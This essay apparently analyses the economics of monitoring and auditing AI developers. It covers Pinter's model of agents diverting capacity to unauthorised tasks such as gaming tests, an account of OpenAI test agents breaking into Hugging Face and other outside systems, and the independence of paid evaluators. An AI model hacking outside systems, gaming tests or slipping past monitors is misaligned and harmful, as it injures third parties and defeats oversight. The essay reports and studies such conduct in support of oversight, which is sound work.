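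Bengio and colleagues explain that AI harms are hard to trace partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility and developers do not publish everything about how they manage risks. They draw a conclusion about the direction of the incentive, not its size. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet on how well these work over time.

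### Pinter's model of a shared risk

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, works out what happens when AI agents' misbehaviour raises a risk that everyone shares. In his basic model, many small firms each own a fixed amount of AI capacity, and events unfold in three steps:

1. An AI agent at each firm divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without producing the software the owner wanted.
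2. The owner sees how much useful work is available and hires staff to go with it.
3. The firms produce. With probability *q*, a common event then destroys part of everyone's income.

The agent's objective has two parts. One is the firm's expected profit and the other is a score from the unauthorised task. If the agent diverts an amount *b*, its objective is

*m* × profit + *ψ* × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

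Here *m* is the share of income that people expect to keep after allowing for the common loss, *ψ* is the weight on the score, and *b*₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops being rewarding. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would lower expected profit by as much as it raises the score. The chance of the common loss is *q* = 1 − exp(−*ξX*), where *X* is the total capacity all agents divert and *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is.

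Prices limit diversion because useful AI work becomes scarcer and more valuable as agents divert more, which gives each agent a reason to do more of it. Wages also fall, since firms with less useful AI work to combine with staff want fewer staff, and lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. With the values in Pinter's main example, if agents diverted half of all capacity, output would fall by 13%, but the value of one more unit of useful work would rise by 74%. Scarcity alone would raise that value by 59%, even if wages stayed the same.

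The shared risk weakens this restraint. More diversion makes the common loss more likely, which lowers expected profits but not the score. Useful work then counts for less in the agent's objective, so the agent diverts more. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. Pinter's example has three:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
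|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

These values are extreme because the common loss in this example destroys 99% of output, but they show how much harm an owner can ignore. Starting from the first row, if every agent diverted one more percentage point of capacity, output would fall by about 0.2%. The chance of the common loss would also rise by about four percentage points, adding an expected loss of roughly 4% of output. Each owner considers its share of the 0.2% fall but ignores its effect on the chance of the common loss, because one small firm barely changes that chance. Owners therefore take into account only about a twentieth of the total harm.

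### How much verification owners buy

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that does not work. More verification lowers *ψ*, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

Pinter finds that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification, even though they ignore the shared risk. An owner who buys verification assumes that wages will stay the same. But when all owners buy more, their agents do more useful work, firms compete for staff and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so agents return to diverting some of the capacity. Verification therefore reduces diversion by less than each owner expected. Without the shared risk, people would be slightly better off if all owners bought a little less. By Pinter's formulas, the wage effect is small when diversion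 is low. In the first row of the table, it cancels just under 2% of the expected reduction in diversion.

The shared risk has the opposite effect, because verification also protects other firms and no owner counts that benefit. If firms keep the same AI capacity, whether more verification raises welfare depends on which effect is larger. In the example above, the benefit to others would be far larger than the wage effect, because the common loss is almost total. With a milder loss, the wage effect could be larger.

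Welfare does rise in the one-sector model if all firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays almost the same while diversion falls, which makes the common loss less likely. A small shift costs owners almost nothing, because at their own best choice the last dollar spent on each earns the same return. This suggests judging firms' monitoring budgets against how much AI they run, since a growing budget may still be too small if capacity has grown faster.

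The result might differ if one large supplier controlled the agents at many firms. Pinter considers an AI controller whose objective includes the profits of all the firms it serves. This controller takes account of more of the shared risk, which encourages useful work, but also of how useful work raises the wages its firms pay, which encourages diversion. Concentration can therefore increase or reduce diversion. By analogy, a developer with many business customers has more reason than any one of them to prevent a loss they would share, provided it can charge them for the protection.

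Pinter's results assume that owners know the agent's objective but cannot directly control how it uses capacity. They also assume that the agent's objective includes profits, since otherwise prices would not influence it, and that the common loss reduces profits more than it reduces the score. Firms in the model cannot switch to a better-behaved AI supplier, an option Pinter suggests adding as a next step. The common loss also falls on all firms and workers, so the model fits the last row of the first table better than the case of a single outside victim.

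Nobody has measured the model's main values. Pinter asked four language models (recent versions of Grok, GPT, Gemini and Claude) for three assessments each of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers implied that agents would divert 1.0–6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be 0.1–1.3%. The shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But two of the 36 scenarios implied a yearly chance of 68% or more. The low diversion is largely an assumption supplied by the language models. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and it cannot show whether the shared risk is small in reality.

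### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI harmed outsiders while testing the hacking abilities of two of its models. Agents running on the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the agents gained administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's systems, copied four private code repositories and read limited internal data. They also misused an account at a second, unnamed service and took over software that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

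OpenAI said it found no effect on its own customers' data or on how its products worked. A customer who cared only about its own losses would therefore have paid nothing to prevent this incident.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and reconstruct about 17,600 events. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. AI providers' safeguards interfered with the investigation because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own hardware instead. Monitoring meant to protect outsiders can therefore also hinder them.

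Hugging Face then asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million and for full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. At the rate reported in August, $100 million would have been less than one day of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's customers lost nothing, but its own costs gave it a financial reason to prevent another attack. It hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, rebuilt some of its systems and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that had done most of the damage.

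Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The break-in ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. A victim with weaker security, or one that OpenAI had not contacted, might never have learned whom to ask for compensation.

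Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, for example, a security tool flagged suspicious activity from an evaluation, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its monitoring therefore produced a useful warning, but nobody used it to stop the tests.

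Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings and later changes comes mainly from the company.

OpenAI made four kinds of change:

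- It restricted network access from its research systems and isolated risky tests more strictly.
- It extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30.
- It expanded training against unauthorised actions and began testing the behaviour of models it uses only internally.
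- It set up a common process for responding to misbehaving models.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate knowing what the agents had done, so the monitoring may work less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

### Failures in testing and failures in products

OpenAI was testing the agents, not running them in a product for a customer. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says customers' versions have system instructions and automated checks that the tests lacked. In OpenAI's early experiments, using the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. The product's automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test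 run that OpenAI checked.

These are OpenAI's own figures, but the difference between the two settings matters if monitoring depends on customers paying for it. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so customers could buy a monitored version of a model that OpenAI was also running with fewer checks. Customers can't learn how the developer monitors its research by testing the product. To protect outsiders from this kind of failure, they would have to ask the developer to monitor its training and testing, and pay for that monitoring through the product's price, even though the product works equally well without it.

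OpenAI later found more cases. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) quotes from a wider review of training and evaluation that the company published on 25 September. OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties", including governments and universities, that its models might have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites. OpenAI described most of the cases as less severe. Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, accuses it of disclosing them slowly and using euphemisms.

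Marcus lists Australian government servers among the targets. The Australian case reportedly involved access to files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If the files contained patients' details, the people harmed would have had no contract with OpenAI and could not have chosen another supplier. Without firm information about the files and the cost of the response, we cannot tell how much harm occurred or who paid for it.

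### How customers reacted

Press coverage of the Hugging Face attack does not appear to mention any customer that cancelled a contract with OpenAI or demanded new terms because of it. This is weak evidence that customers did not care, because business contracts are usually confidential, many run for a year or more, and a customer can move work to another developer without announcing it.

OpenAI's revenue is also inconclusive. *The Business Times* reported in August that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that it was close to $70 billion. If both figures are right, customers did not leave en masse. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two reports, so revenue might have risen faster without the attack.

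A better test would compare what similar customers spent with OpenAI and with its competitors before and after 21 July, when OpenAI revealed its part in the attack. Researchers could also offer business buyers two versions of an AI service that protect the buyer equally well, but one also protects outsiders and costs more. Any extra that buyers paid would measure how much they value protecting outsiders.

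Buyers would not have to care very much about outsiders to pay for monitoring. In case 3 of the break-even table, monitoring cost $4,000 a year, saved the buyer $1,500 and saved outsiders $23,500. A buyer who valued each dollar saved for outsiders at about 11 cents would pay for it. But that buyer would be at a disadvantage against competitors who cared less about outsiders.

Customers may also react to an attack on someone else out of self-interest, because they learn about their own risk from it. The buyer in case 3 would pay for monitoring if it came to believe that the yearly chance of failure was 1.4% rather than 0.5%. A company that read about the Hugging Face attack might well worry that an AI agent could damage its own systems. But it would then buy checks on its own agents, which would protect outsiders only when the checks that caught harm to the company also happened to catch harm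 to others.

### Pressure from people who are not customers

Harm to outsiders can still cost a developer money, because employees may leave, investors may fear lawsuits or new regulations, and governments may intervene. A company that expects any of these has a reason to monitor even if its customers don't care about that harm.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for stricter regulation and slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arranged meetings with senior US officials and lawmakers, according to Antena 3's *Modelele AI „evadate” ale OpenAI au petrecut 4 zile pe internet*, which relays Politico's reporting. Altman was also due to discuss the incident with Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, but its chief executive later said he saw no malicious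 intent by OpenAI.

Customers probably had little to do with OpenAI's first response, because OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and told the public the next day, before most customers could have complained. It may have acted partly because it expected complaints, and it had customers in mind when it assured them that their data was safe. But that assurance concerned customers' own losses. OpenAI took later steps, including a pledge in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, while politicians and the press were watching closely. The public record does not show how much of the pressure for those steps came from them and how much came from customers.

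Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to put pressure on OpenAI. It could detect the attack, publish its findings and negotiate as a well-known company whose services OpenAI used. Many of the website owners that OpenAI notified in September may not have known that its models had affected them, and so could not have put pressure on OpenAI until it had looked for the harm and told them.

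## Whether auditors paid by developers stay independent

An outside auditor could look for harm to people who do not yet know that a developer's models have affected them. But the developer usually chooses the auditor and pays its fee, while the customers and outsiders who rely on the report pay nothing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor in this position has to wonder whether it will stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

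Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and expects to lose the client if it reports it. If the auditor stays silent, there is a chance *q* that somebody exposes it, and it then loses every client. Let *w* be the share of the auditor's business that comes from this client. By reporting the fault, the auditor keeps 1 − *w* of its business. By staying silent, it keeps all of its business with probability 1 − *q*. An auditor that cares only about money therefore reports the fault when

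*w* ≤ *q*.

An auditor that earns half its income from one developer will stay honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 50%, while one that earns 5% of its income from that developer needs only a 5% chance. This estimate is too pessimistic about auditors who value accuracy for its own sake and developers who would keep a critical auditor. But it shows why the number of clients and the chance of a later check matter. That chance may be small in AI because few outsiders can repeat an auditor's work.

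Audit fees are only one source of influence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists others, including shares in the developer, which former employees often cannot sell for some time, and the hope of a later job there. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions in consulting fees from it before Enron collapsed in 2001.

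### Why customers rarely hire the auditor themselves

Customers could avoid the conflict by hiring an auditor together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers and auditing it costs $450,000, the middle of the range Brundage and colleagues gave for a limited audit. If the findings are worth $2,000 to each customer, the audit is worth $2 million in total, and the customers could fund it by contributing $450 each.

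Every customer can read a published report, including those that paid nothing. A customer's $450 makes a difference only if the audit would not happen without it. Paying is worthwhile only if the customer sees at least a 22.5% chance of that, which is unlikely when 999 others might pay instead.

Keeping the report confidential would give customers a reason to contribute but leave outsiders with no information. Confidentiality is also hard to enforce. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers instead, and one common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

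Businesses have sometimes pooled money for inspections. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded what became the first TÜV, an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Only owners who joined could have their boilers inspected. An audit of a shared AI model, by contrast, covers the model that every customer uses, including those who did not pay for the audit. Customers could more easily pool money to test their own deployments, since each would receive results about its own system.

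A very large customer might benefit enough from an audit to pay for all of it. The customer would still need the developer's consent, because only the developer can give an auditor access to its training records and internal systems.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit regular reports from private environmental auditors, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half continued under the old system, and the rest came under new rules:

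1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which the study calls back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Engineers took similar measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit.

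Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the most severe penalties.

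In the rule above, random assignment and central payment reduce *w* almost to zero, because a plant can no longer switch auditors. Back-checks increase *q*. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed or whether central payment would have worked alone.

The Gujarat results support paying AI auditors independently and having their work independently checked, but the effect may differ in size. Gujarat's plants had to accept an auditor, and the regulator could punish them for what the auditor found, whereas a developer that agreed to an audit voluntarily can refuse the next one. An engineer could also repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but a second AI evaluator can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the same version of the model and grants access to it.

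### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of the risk in letting a company pay for its own rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked the rating one agency was likely to give could go to another. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

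The rating agencies' earlier switch to charging bond issuers provides more direct evidence. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

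Payment by issuers only partly explains why credit ratings failed in 2008. Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better. Mortgage securities were newer and more complex, a few banks supplied much of the business, and the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall in many places at once. AI auditing shares the first two problems, since its methods are new and it has few large potential clients.

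The comparison with credit rating agencies also fits poorly because AI customers face no rule like those that pushed banks and pension funds towards highly rated securities. Those rules made a good rating valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. AI developers therefore have less to gain from a flattering report, but they can more easily go without one. Some of the best-known AI evaluators also take no fee from the companies they examine.

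### Who funds AI evaluators

Evaluators of advanced AI were mostly small non-profits in late 2026, although large consultancies had begun to enter the field. METR, which had fewer than 50 full-time employees, announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It reported $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC.

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in new commitments to the organisation in October 2024. That is more than METR received in contributions that year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because donors can spread a commitment over several years. The increase is still large. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, the new commitments could cover more than 100 limited audits, although METR also plans to spend them on research.

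METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small income from advising the European AI Office. None of this money is payment from customers for monitoring. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it does not accept donations from employees of those that build the most advanced models. In an undated post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR described an earlier policy that allowed donations from such employees, but excluded senior decision-makers and kept these gifts below half of METR's funding.

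METR also took no payment for its part in investigating the Hugging Face attack. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* extends that policy to all of METR's risk assessments. METR does accept free use of the companies' models.

Vals AI, a for-profit company, measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Its investors presumably expect customers to pay later. Vals AI may find customers more easily than METR, because a law firm that uses its results to choose a better model for legal work benefits directly. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their systems, and these studies mostly benefit people who would never commission them.

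Other evaluators charge the organisations they work for. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo Research generally asks for fair market value. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. These rules remove some incentives to favour a developer, but the developer can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

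The public record does not show what share of evaluators' income comes from companies that buy AI, though it appears to be small for the non-profit evaluators. These customers contribute indirectly when a developer uses its revenue to pay an evaluator or give it free computing, but these customers do not choose the evaluator or the questions it asks.

### Access without a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on its goodwill. METR disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and receives free computing, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people working on an evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

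A developer can limit an evaluation by controlling access, without threatening the evaluator. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for working conditions in AI evaluation, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

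Evaluators who depend on developers for access have still published unwelcome findings. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. The researchers found new weaknesses at both companies. These reports show that companies will let outsiders publish some criticism, but they cannot show what evaluators would have found with access that a company refused.

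### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". An evaluator with such access could read internal documents, follow a model through training and ask staff about problems missing from formal reports.

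Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, citing its urgency, but said in its announcement that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also discussing a pilot in which METR and other non-profits would use their own money. Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to companies. An evaluation that damaged Anthropic's reputation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, much as a critical audit could have cost Arthur Andersen its consulting fees. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict.

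OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

| Assessor | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold some information |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The work covers less than METR had proposed |
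| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the clearest terms on payment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no fee for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can read it before release and ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction could hide the kind of result that outsiders most need, because an unreleased model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. The full report will go to a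 safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

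Transluce plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined to give, so readers can see where the assessment is weakest. They cannot tell from a refusal, however, whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing result.

These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

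Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors credible and the work valuable, particularly as no law required OpenAI to start it, but he agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

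Customers may have contributed to the pressure behind these agreements, but OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety while it was still negotiating with assessors. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated the company's rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

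OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. The public evidence does not show what information the employees shared, or whether OpenAI would have responded the same way to a similar breach that did not involve evaluators.

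The dispute could still affect later assessments. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators may learn less from interviews, no matter who pays the evaluators. A written rule protecting employees who answer evaluators' questions would reduce that fear, provided it also specified what employees must keep confidential.

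### Proposed safeguards

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine, and imposing cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms, so that a developer cannot shop for the auditor that demands the least. Another body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for US financial auditors.

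Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures. METR and SecureBio already publish many of their ties and working conditions voluntarily, and a disclosure requirement would have made Anthropic and Accenture mention their other business. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A customer who learns that an auditor depends on a developer still has to guess how much to discount the auditor's report.

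Cooling-off periods, which make auditors wait before working for a developer they have audited, weaken the incentive to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired. They also reduce the supply of auditors in a field where few people have the necessary skills. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. A long cooling-off period would exclude some of the people best able to find faults, but a short one might have little effect.

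Another safeguard limits how much revenue an auditor can take from one client, which reduces *w* directly. The international ethics code for accountants treats dependence as a concern when a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. That threshold would be hard to apply to AI. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord would get almost 17% of its income from each if they all paid the same amount. It would need other work to stay below 15%, and a consultancy might find that work by selling the same developers' products, as Accenture does.

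Back-checks would make hidden faults more likely to be exposed. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on a preserved copy of the model and publish any large differences. If 20% of reports received a check that always exposed a hidden fault, an auditor could earn up to 20% of its income from one developer before staying silent about a fault became profitable. The second evaluator would need the same internal evidence as the first, since it could miss a concealed fault if it saw only the public product.

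### Four possible payers

The choice of payer affects more than independence. An auditor also needs access to evidence and enough steady income to keep its staff.

| Payer | Independence | Access | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak if the developer can replace a critical auditor | Easiest to arrange, but on the developer's terms | Lasts as long as the developer wants it |
| Pooled levy | Strong if the pool chooses the auditor | Good only if contributors must admit the auditor | Strong if the levy is compulsory |
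| Insurer | Mixed, because the insurer bears some losses but may earn less after a better audit | The insurer can require it as a condition of cover | Lasts while insurers sell the cover |
| Philanthropy | Strong on fees, weaker if the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill | Depends on the developer's consent | Depends on donors' priorities |

Philanthropy has allowed METR to investigate questions that no customer commissioned. Its funding grew quickly in 2026, but donors can stop giving just as quickly, and even a well-funded independent evaluator may have to wait for a developer to grant access. Insurers can insist on access, but they have reason to examine only the losses they cover. A developer can provide both money and access immediately, as Anthropic did, but it can also withdraw them.

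A levy would need very little of the industry's revenue. Axios reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, so a 0.02% charge would raise $14 million a year from that company alone, more than METR received in total contributions in 2024. If OpenAI passed on the full charge, a customer's $100 bill would rise by two cents.

Taking the choice of auditor away from developers is the harder part. If every developer paid into the pool but still picked its own auditor, an auditor that offended a developer would still lose the work, and *w* would hardly change. In Gujarat's experiment, the plants neither paid nor chose their auditors. AI developers could voluntarily agree to the same arrangement, but those that expected a bad report would gain most by staying out. Customers could refuse to buy from developers outside the pool. That would cost them far less than organising an audit themselves,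 though each customer would again be tempted to leave it to others.
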